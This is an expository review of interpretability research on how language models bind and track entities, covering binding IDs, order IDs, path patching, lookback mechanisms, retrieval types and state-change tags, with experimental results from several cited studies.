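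They prepared a second text with the letters exchanged, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", and copied only the activations at the end of each line into the first text. The words at these positions are the same in both texts and come in the same order. According to the binding ID account, their activations therefore hold the same content and the same tags, so copying them should have no effect. But copying them almost completely switched the model to the letters of the second text. The model must have stored the letter together with the option, which is direct binding.

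Both the task and the model differ from those in the main experiments, so it isn't clear which accounts for the change. Either way, binding IDs are a common method but not the only one.

### Order of mention as a direction

If the tags are 0, 1, 2 and so on, they may record the order in which the text mentions things. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested this in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* by giving a model lists of seven boxes that begin, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and having it complete "Box Z contains the". They call a box's place in the list its ordering ID, or order ID.

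They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. Unlike a probe, it uses no labels. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned. The pattern also appeared in models from the Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia families.

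To test whether this order affects the answer, Dai and colleagues took the activation x of the first box in the question and moved it along the direction:

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

B projects a vector onto the subspace they had found, and Bᵀ maps the result back. The number v is the length of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit. In one text the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the unedited answer for Box Z was "coffee":

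| Steps added | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

According to Dai and colleagues, "map" repeats because each place in the order occupies a range along the direction rather than a single point, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Across data sets covering six relations, such as people selling or moving objects, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place. A second edit, which added the average difference between the first box and a later one within the subspace, had similar effects.

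A direction that sorts boxes by order might be sorting them by token position, since later boxes come later in the text. Dai and colleagues checked this in several ways. When they put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, the coordinate along the direction remained strongly correlated with order and had almost no correlation with filler length. They also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first box. If one step along the direction meant a shift in token position, the edited vector would point to an interjection, but the model still moved on to the second object.

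The researchers also rewrote the texts so that no object was in any box, with phrases like "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order coordinates of apple and Box E were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. This suggests that the direction encodes when the text mentions something, whether or not the text states a relation. In a list with one object per box, that is enough for the direction to work as a tag.

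They also report that Float-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, responded about twice as strongly to the edit as Llama2-7B. They suggest that this may partly explain why the tuned model tracks entities better. But they used a larger scale factor for Float-7B (5) than for Llama2-7B (3), which could produce much of the difference.

### Why these experiments go beyond decoding

In both studies, the experimenters predicted the wrong answer before each edit, and the model usually gave it. Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags in the text, where the information is stored, while Dai and colleagues changed the order ID in the question, which determines what the model retrieves. Both edits produced the error expected from a mismatch between storage and retrieval.

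These interventions differ in how closely they match the model's normal operation. Swapping two tags gives each item a tag that ordinary texts also produce. Shifting an activation by six steps with a scale factor of 3 may take it outside the range the model usually encounters, though this is less of a concern for the version that uses average differences. More broadly, researchers disagree about whether an edit within a subspace can work through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

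Neither study explains how the model assigns the tags. Feng and Steinhardt held the other tokens fixed and examined only how the model reads the stored information. Dai and colleagues looked only at activations in the question. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied this by training small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which the network should continue with "tall".

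Exchanging the tags flipped the answer 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% of the time with larger ones. The rate fell from 100% to 44% as more of the vocabulary was tied to a single role in training. Varied data therefore seems to favour tags, because a network can't rely on memorised associations between particular words. A network without attention also reached 100%, so tags don't require attention, at least in networks this small.

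### What later work kept and revised

Models mark items by something other than their names, and editing the mark changes which answer they give. That idea has held up, but order of mention has turned out to be a less complete explanation than it first seemed. Most of Feng and Steinhardt's texts had two or three pairs, and Dai and colleagues' had seven. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that in lists of twenty groups, order reliably identifies the first and last but becomes imprecise in the middle, where the model also retrieves answers by other means.

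A single number per entity is also not enough when a text gives several attributes for each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a subspace with two main directions, one for the order of the people and one for the order of the relations. Each attribute occupies a cell in the resulting grid, so Berlin is at person 2, relation 2.

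The question took the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to infer the relation from the example. Shifting the example city along the relation direction lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the activations within the subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while the same disturbance in a random subspace had little effect.

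In the 2026 experiments, a projection fitted to one subject area, such as cities, recovered the grid with uneven success in other areas, and improved once the researchers shifted the activations by an estimated offset. This qualifies Feng and Steinhardt's suggestion that a model might reserve one subspace for tags whatever the task. The results also qualify the earlier claim that tags are abstract, since relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates.

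Almost all the texts in this work were synthetic, and in the 2023 and 2024 experiments the bindings never changed. A box that held the coffee at the start still held it at the end, so one tag per pair was enough. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) later applied tag interventions to texts in which two boxes swap contents.

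The questions also covered a narrow range. The furthest from plain lookup was a test on LLaMA-65b in which the model read where Elizabeth lives and which colours the residents of various cities like, then had to name the colour Elizabeth likes. Exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both restored it to within two points of the control. So the tags can affect a further step of reasoning. But the first step is still to retrieve what the text says about Elizabeth, which requires knowing which attribute is hers. Answering "Is anyone tall?" doesn't require knowing who has which attribute, and success on lookups gives no reason to expect that exchanging tags would change the answer.

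## Interventions on the heads that retrieve a bound entity

Feng and Steinhardt showed that exchanging tags changes a model's answers, but they did not show which parts of the model read the tags or how a match between two tags produces a word. Only attention heads copy information between tokens, so several studies have searched for the heads that lead from the tag to the answer and tested what those heads pass on.

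### Patching one path at a time

Take the two-head method for "Who is tall?", and suppose an experimenter replaces the output of the first head, which writes to "tall", with its output from a text about Carol. If the answer changes, the second head may be responsible, but so may any other component that reads from "tall". Path patching restricts the change to one route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The experimenter chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream. The method then takes four runs:

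1. Run the model on the original text and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a second text and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original text again with the sender's output from the second text, holding all other heads at their saved outputs from the original. Record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original text once more, replace only the receiver with the recorded value, and measure the change in the logits.

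Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through a third head. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a route through an MLP counts as part of the direct connection.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) summarises how researchers find a whole circuit. They start with the heads that affect the logits most directly, then look for the heads that most affect those, and continue until they can account for the behaviour.

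*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. The researchers stress that the method identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour on a particular set of texts, but not what those parts compute. They also found that a plausible circuit can leave out a great deal. In a two-layer model, they tested a standard explanation of how two heads continue a repeated phrase. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the heads that complete the phrase, the explanation scored 28.2%, and 48.6% after they added further paths.

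### Four groups of heads in the box task

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, applied path patching to a version of the box task in which nothing moves. Each text places seven objects in seven boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The description puts the object first, as in "The apple is in Box F", so that the model can't answer by continuing a string it has seen. The second text for each patch had random objects, labels and questions.

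In Llama-7B, they found 90 heads this way and removed those that contributed little, which left 72. These fall into four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Main source of their information | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the description | Their own clause | Not established |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the description | The object's position |
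| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token | "F" in the question | The object's position |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token | "apple" | The object itself |

The transmitters affect the fetchers' queries and so determine where the fetchers attend. The word "apple" reaches the last token directly from its own position in the description, without passing through either "F".

To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. Accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for the whole model, while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The circuit is therefore enough to reproduce the model's accuracy on this task. Removing the structure readers lowered the circuit's accuracy to 46% but the whole model's only to 58%, and removing the value fetchers lowered the circuit's to zero but the model's only to 19%. This means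 some heads outside the circuit either contribute all along or take over when heads in the circuit are removed.

### Position, label or object

Path patching shows that the transmitters matter to the fetchers, but not what they transmit. It could be the object's name, the label of the box or the object's position. To separate these, Prakash and colleagues designed pairs of texts for which each possibility predicts a different answer. In a shortened version, the original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. The experimenters patched in the outputs of chosen heads from a second text with other objects and boxes:

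- If the second text asks about a box that holds a cup, heads that carry the object should make the model answer "cup", a word absent from the original text.
- If the second text's question names Box Y, heads that carry the label should make it answer "pot".
- If the second text asks about its third box, heads that carry the position should make it answer "cross".

An optimisation procedure then selected the heads in each group that best produced each answer. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Five of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried its position. The structure readers had no clear effect in any of the three tests.

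Position here means something close to an order ID. In further tests on the transmitters, the second text contained filler words or different punctuation, and the model still gave the object at the matching place in 34–38% of cases, compared with about 14% by chance. The rate fell to 18% when the relevant clause said that the object was *not* in the box, and to 16% when it named the box before the object. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model counts pairs from the start of the text and also records how the object and the box are related. Position can't fully explain the model's answers, since even the highest of these rates leaves most of them unexplained.

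### What fine-tuning changed

The same study compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on users' conversations with chatbots, and Goat-7B and Float-7B on arithmetic. For each model, the table gives the accuracy of the whole model and the accuracy when only the 72 heads found in Llama-7B are active.

| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
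|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| Float-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Most of the ability in the arithmetic models therefore comes from heads that already performed the task in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each. Both circuits included most of the base model's 72 heads, and their groups of heads had the same functions as in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened and extended an existing mechanism.

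One result suggests that Llama-7B already had part of the ability. With only the 175 heads of the Goat circuit active, the base model scored 77%, compared with its usual 66%. Some of the heads that this test switched off had apparently been lowering its accuracy.

To find where the gain arises, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and patched the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but those outputs already contain the retrieved object, which weakens the evidence. Replacing the transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially. Because these outputs carry position and not the object, this result is better evidence that fine-tuning sharpened the signal used to find the object.

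The gain from arithmetic tuning may depend on the format, since the arithmetic-tuned Llama that Kim and colleagues tested did worse than its base model on untouched boxes.

### Lookbacks

A year later, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, described a more general pattern called a lookback. They compare it to a computer program following a pointer to a place in memory. The model copies one piece of information, such as an order ID, to an earlier token and a later one. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and the model stores a payload next to it, which is information it may need later. The copy at the later token is the pointer. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The match is strongest where the pointer and address come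 from the same source, so the head reads the payload stored there.

Working this way is useful because a model processes the text before the question. It can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can label information for retrieval at later tokens.

The researchers studied lookbacks in stories about what people believe. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. With no further information, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and the right answer to a question about what Bob believes it contains is "unknown".

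Most of the small models they tried did badly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, their main subject, was right 95% of the time on stories like this one and 92% when the story also stated who could see whom. On their account, it answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" in five steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an order ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
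2. It copies the IDs of the character and the container to the token for the drink, where they serve as an address. The vector at "coffee" then holds the address (character 2, container 2) and the payload "drink 2".
3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" supply the pointer (character 2, container 2), which reaches the last token.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and a head brings back the payload. The last token now encodes "drink 2", but not yet the word "coffee". This is the binding lookback.
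5. "Drink 2" serves as a new pointer. It matches the ID at "coffee", and a head copies the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

For Bob and the cup, the pointer would be (character 1, container 2). Neither drink has that address, which fits the right answer, "unknown".

### Testing the steps

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories and patched one layer at a time. In the pairs summarised here, the answer to the original story is "coffee", and where the second story has new drinks, its answer is "tea".

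| Tokens patched | Second story | Predicted answer | Layers with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks frozen | Order reversed, new drinks | beer | 20–34 |
| Both drinks | Same sentences in reverse order | beer | 33–38 |
| Last token | Order reversed, new drinks | beer | 34–52 |
| Last token | Order reversed, new drinks | tea | After 56 |

Patching the last token's vector from the second story into the original story at layers 34 to 52 makes the model output "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories. Carla and her cup come first in the second story, so the patched vector encodes "drink 1", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the vector had already contained the answer, the model would have output "tea", as it did in all 80 cases when the patch came after layer 56. The researchers infer that the answer lookback takes place between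 layers 52 and 56.

Patching the drinks replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" in one story with the vectors for the same words from the other story. This kept the words the same but swapped their addresses and payloads. Carla's pointer then led to "beer".

Patching the activations at the character and container tokens changed the answer only when the activations at the drink tokens were frozen. Without freezing, the new IDs spread to both the addresses and the pointer, so these still matched, just as the tags did when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets.

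In other stories where the right answer was "unknown", Prakash and colleagues changed only the order ID of the character in the question. The pointer then matched one of the drinks, and the model named that drink. The story states what is in the cup whichever character the question names, so the order ID affects which attribute the model recalls and also helps determine whether the model attributes a belief about the cup's contents to that character.

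### When one character can see another

This could still be a lookup with two keys, since a character in these stories knows about a container only after filling it. A harder version adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Now Bob should also believe that the cup contains coffee, and the model has to combine the statement that Bob can observe Carla with the sentence about what she did.

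The researchers took a story in which the answer was "unknown" and patched in activations from a story where the character in the question could see the other character. Patching the sentences about seeing at layers 10 to 23 made the model answer with the drink. Patching the question and the tokens after it had the same effect from layer 31 onwards. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did.

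A third lookback would explain the gap. In those layers, the model would already have split the information into an address in the sentences about seeing and a pointer in the question, so changing only one would leave them mismatched. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload is the order ID of the observed character, which is consistent with their results from blocking attention to earlier sentences.

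Repeating the tests on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. There is also preliminary evidence that the model uses the same steps on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about true and false beliefs, although it encodes the pointers in different directions there. With three characters, all three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none reliably solved the version with statements about seeing. The interventions used only stories the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes.

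Two papers from July 2026 build on this account. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes where a value is stored from a signal that selects between the truth and a character's belief. That signal may be close to the source of a lookback's pointer, but the paper notes that its interventions did not test the match between queries and keys. Its companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), treats the lookback and the selecting signal as two stages of one mechanism.

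### Three ways to find the same entity

The belief stories have two or three characters. In lists of up to twenty groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine three kinds of retrieval. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. The last token could carry any of these:

- The place of the group, here the fourth. This is positional retrieval.
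- The name in the question, "Tim", which leads to the group that contains it. This is lexical retrieval.
- A pointer to the answer's own token, "tea". This is reflexive retrieval.

Models use reflexive retrieval because attention runs only backwards, even though it seems to require having found the answer already. If the question is "Who loves tea?" and the answer is "Tim", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later in the list. Matching "tea" in the question against that vector would fail. But the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" in the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there and then to the last token.

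Ordinarily the three methods give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Ann. They took the vector at its last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original run:

| Retrieval | What the patched vector carries | Answer in the original text |
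|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect from the patch | – | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have moved the word itself instead of a pointer to it. So the researchers changed "pie" in the second text to "cod", which the original text doesn't contain. The model did not say "cod" after a patch at the same layer, but it did after a patch one layer later. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original text, and the later one held the word.

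Blocking attention gave further evidence that reflexive and lexical retrieval take different routes. In questions that depend on reflexive retrieval, blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the question's entity to its earlier mention and the token after that mention cut accuracy to 6%. In questions where lexical retrieval was available, blocking attention from the question's entity to every entity in the list left accuracy at 90%.

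### Why position blurs in the middle

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and ran two of those models on all ten of their tasks. The results were similar across models and tasks. Position accounted for nearly all answers at the two ends of a list of twenty groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% in Gemma-2-2B, the model they examined most closely. Many of the other answers came from groups near the patched position, as if the model had located that position only roughly.

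The encoding seems to be the cause. Linear probes could easily distinguish the first and last groups from the others, but the activations of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. The ranges that Dai and colleagues found for neighbouring places may overlap when there are many places. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a list of twenty, the results still depended mostly on the number of groups rather than the length of the text.

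To compensate, models relied more on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group and more on lexical retrieval when it came last.

In their 2024 study of the box circuit, Prakash and colleagues used texts that put the object before the label, so by this argument the model could not have used lexical retrieval. Their test for position also used a second text with different objects, so a reflexive pointer would have had nothing to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position when lexical and reflexive retrieval fail in this way. Prakash and colleagues were probably right that the heads in their circuit pass on position, but their design was poorly suited to finding lexical or reflexive signals.

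### Predicting the model's outputs

To check whether the three methods are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to after a patch. N is a bell curve centred on i_P with width σ. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The width σ and the weights w_lex and w_ref vary with the position in the list.

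They fitted the formula to 70% of 8,000 averaged probability distributions from Gemma-2-2B and tested it on another 15%. Each distribution corresponds to one combination of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of twenty. The scores below measure how similar the predicted and actual distributions are, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Methods included | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
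|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All but lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All but reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All but positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper mainly compares its full formula, which scores 0.95, with exact position alone, which scores 0.44, worse on average than spreading the probability evenly. This comparison understates how useful position is. Position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84 when the formula allows for the blur in the signal, so much of the shortfall comes from treating a vague signal as precise. The rest comes from leaving out the other two methods.

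These scores come from runs in which the patch made the three methods disagree. When the researchers made position agree with whichever of the other two was strong for that question, the model consistently gave their shared answer. In ordinary text all three agree, so a patch that disturbs only one may change nothing.

The mixture also shifts in longer texts. The formula's pattern held at first when filler sentences separated the groups, even when the text was ten times as long. As the filler grew towards 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise, until little positional information remained for the first half of the list except for its first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

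## Interventions when an entity's state changes

In the lists and stories discussed so far, the bindings were fixed. For example, once Carla filled the cup with coffee, it held coffee for the rest of the text. When objects move during a text, as in the full box task, correct answers alone can't show whether a model keeps a running record of every box or gathers the relevant sentences once the question appears.

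The vector a transformer computes at the first mention of "Box 1" stays the same whatever the text says later, so a model that keeps a running record of the box's state would have to write each update at later tokens, for example at the full stop after each operation. A model that works out the state only when asked needs just the original sentences and a way to combine them at the question. The two procedures leave different information at the tokens before the question, and researchers have examined those tokens.

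### Probing for every box and for one box

Tang and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used the box task with the object named before the box in every phrase, as in "The apple is in Box 0". The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the vector at this last "the", separately for each layer, with one probe for each of the 100 possible objects. There were three sets:

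- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
- Local probes predict whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- Mention probes predict whether the text mentions the object at all.

If the model kept a record of every box, the global probes should succeed whichever box the question is about. A text mentions only a few of the 100 objects, so a probe could score well by always predicting "absent". The researchers therefore also report accuracy on the mentioned objects alone.

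On that measure, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B scored below 0.3 in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so some information about the other objects reached the last token, but apparently not their locations. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 overstates the difference between the probes, because a global probe chooses among eight answers and a local probe between two. Most of the objects in a text are also outside the box in question, so with one object in each of seven boxes, a local probe that always answered "no" would be right 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. At the last "the", the local probes found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct (precision). At the box's number, two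 tokens earlier, recall was 36% and precision 9%. So information about the box's contents does seem to appear at the end of the question, after the model has read which box the question is about.

These results make it unlikely that the last token holds a linear encoding of all seven boxes. A record could still exist elsewhere, perhaps spread over the latest mention of each box. To look for one, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box numbers inside the operations to predict what each box held at that point. Recall was 29% and precision 13% for CodeLlama-13B; for Llama-3.1-70B, recall was 51% and precision 15%. But these probes used only the last layer, where a vector in the middle of a text mainly serves to predict the next word. They could have missed a record in the middle layers or one that isn't linear.

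*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that a token before a change can help retrieve the new value even if a probe can't decode that value from it. The token can't encode the new value, but it can encode an address that a later token associates with that value.

The prompt also matters. The probing experiments used prompts without worked examples, and with those prompts CodeLlama-13B gave a box's exact contents only 12.6% of the time after one operation on the box, even excluding empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B was right 28.8% of the time after one operation, counting empty boxes, and 91.3% with two worked examples in the prompt. A model that often fails might lack a record that a more successful one would have.

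The model could also process changes in order at the last token, working through the operations layer by layer, with the opening state in an early layer and each later state in a deeper one. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes for the box's earlier states and reported the results for texts that the model had answered correctly. Probe accuracy for the earlier states peaked around the same layers as for the final state, rather than in earlier layers. It was also lower, as one would expect if the probes were picking up the objects that the states have in common. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant clauses in parallel once it has the question.

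CodeLlama-13B's mistakes with added objects fit this account. When a text added objects to a box that already held some, the model gave the full contents only about 19% of the time. It often named only the original objects or only the added ones. This error is easier to explain if the model looks up the original and added objects separately than if it reads from one up-to-date entry. Path patching found a circuit for each lookup, both similar to the static retrieval circuit. The two circuits shared few early heads but passed on the object's position in the same subspace.

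### The remove tag

Removal is harder to study because the model succeeds by not producing a word. Tang and colleagues first compared logits for the same text with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the apple's logit the least, so the apple fell in the ranking. The apple also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a different box than the one in the question. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested behaved similarly.

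They suspected that the model marks removed objects with a tag that lowers their scores later. To find it, they trained 700 probes, one for each pair of an object and a box, to classify the pair as non-existent, existing or removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes decoded the removal at both "jar" and "2". Over all operations, they were more accurate at the box token than at the object token.

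The next step was to erase what the probes had found. At one of the two tokens, in one layer at a time, the researchers replaced the vector h with

h′ = (I − P)h

where P projects onto the directions that the probe reads. If the model uses the information at that token, it should now list the jar as if it were still in the box, and keep the rest of the contents. They tried this on 100 texts that CodeLlama-13B had answered correctly.

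Erasing information about the removal at the object token in the early layers made the model name the removed object again. Erasing it at the box token did not, even in many layers at once, and neither did pushing the box token's vector across the probe's decision boundary or strengthening the signal for "existing" there. Interventions on Llama-3.1-70B gave the same pattern. Probes decode the removal well from the box token, but these tests give no evidence that the model uses that information when it lists the contents.

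Accuracy is higher at the box token because of the move operations. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", "apple" comes before either box, so at that token the model can't yet determine which box loses the apple. Without the moves, the probes at the object token were almost perfect, while those at the box token got noticeably worse. The contrast with the erasing experiment holds whichever token scores higher, because it requires only that the removal be decodable at the box token, and it is.

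An edit at one token could also have no effect because a second copy elsewhere was enough to produce the answer. Here, erasing the tag at "jar" was enough to restore the jar, so the box token did not make up for the loss. However, "Box 2" comes after "jar", so an early edit at "jar" may also have changed what the box token copied from it. Freezing the box token during the edit, as Feng and Steinhardt froze later tokens, would prevent that change.

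When a text puts a new object into a box, erasing the "existing" signal at the box token made the model leave out the new object and keep the original contents. Erasing it at the object token often made the model lose the original contents too, usually naming an object mentioned next to the right one instead. Information at the box token thus affects the answer after a "put" but not after a "remove", although the same kind of probe can read it in both cases.

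### Failures that the tag predicts

A tag on "jar" that doesn't specify a box would remove the jar from every box. In the standard box task this does no harm, since each object is in only one box and the text removes it only from there. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should cause a mistake:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 3 should still contain the hat.
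- **Two objects with one name.** Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **Reintroduction.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The failure rate below is the share of texts in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at the object token made the model treat the object as present.

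| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with one name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Reintroduction | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

This is strong evidence for the tag in the smaller model, because the prediction came from the model's activations and no text in the original box task could have revealed the problem. Some of the failures in the first row may have another cause, since a charitable reader might take "Remove the hat from Box 0" as a slip for Box 3. The text with two pills is harder to read as a slip, and its failure rates are lower but still substantial.

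The repairs link the failures to the tag more directly, but this evidence has limits. Each rate comes from the single layer that worked best, which biases it upward. The 50% for Llama-3.1-70B on reintroduction is based on about three texts, because only 1% of 300 failed. In the smaller model, erasing the tag seldom fixed reintroduction. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to order the removal and the later "put" correctly, which erasing a tag can't do.

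Llama-3.1-70B handled reintroduction almost perfectly, so it must have some way to take order into account or favour the later mention. The logit comparison also suggests a weaker, box-specific mechanism, because removing an object from the box in question lowered the object's rank more than removing it from another box. It is unknown how either signal reaches the answer. Patching in a whole removal sentence, to test whether the sentence passes on an object's position, changed the answer as predicted in at most about 15% of texts.

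### Remapping tags after a swap

Looking for the last sentence that mentions an object isn't a reliable way to find its location if the text can move the object without naming it. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied such a case in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the next sentence is "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." The model should then answer "sock" when asked what Box R contains.

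In terms of binding IDs, the opening sentences give the three pairs the tags 0, 1 and 2. A running record would bind the sock to Box R straight after the swap. The alternative that Oh and Demberg propose leaves the original bindings alone and changes the tag during retrieval. For a swap between the boxes with tags i and j, the rule is

ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; and k otherwise

A question about Box R supplies tag 0, the rule turns it into 1, and tag 1 leads to "sock" in the opening description.

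In the first experiment, patching single tokens in Gemma2-9B showed that information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes travelled through the swap sentence. If the model had kept a running record, information about the sock should have passed through the swap sentence too.

They also compared a patch at the full stop after the swap with one at the colon where the answer begins, and asked about all three boxes. The patch at the colon had a stronger effect, but an effect at the final token is weak evidence on its own. The result at the full stop is more informative. If the model had stored the new arrangement there, the patch should have changed the answer for every box that differed, but it affected only one box. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra swap added as a distraction.

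Path patching then located a circuit of 38 attention heads out of 672 in Gemma2-9B. One head passes on the swap, nine update the position, 17 bring the resolved tag to the final token, and 11 retrieve the object. With every other head fixed at its average output, the circuit had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. Answers were correct if the right object had the highest logit among the three candidates, so the random sets did no better than guessing. The circuit preserved less of the correct object's average lead, which fell from 8.87 logits in the full model to 2.76.

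The 17 heads that bring the tag to the final token should work as a pointer, determining where the model attends without carrying the object. To test this, the researchers copied only these heads' attention weights from a second text into the model's run on the original. When the answer to the second text was in the first position, the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the second text had the same arrangement but a new object, "egg", the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26. The rise for "rabbit" is good evidence of a pointer. The result for "egg" adds little, because attention weights contain no words and "egg" isn't in the original text.

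If these heads match tags, shifting the tag in either the query or the keys should redirect attention, and shifting both should cancel out. The table shows the results for all four models. The last three columns give the change in the log ratio of attention on the other tag to attention on the original one, so a positive number means attention moved toward the other tag.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
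|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
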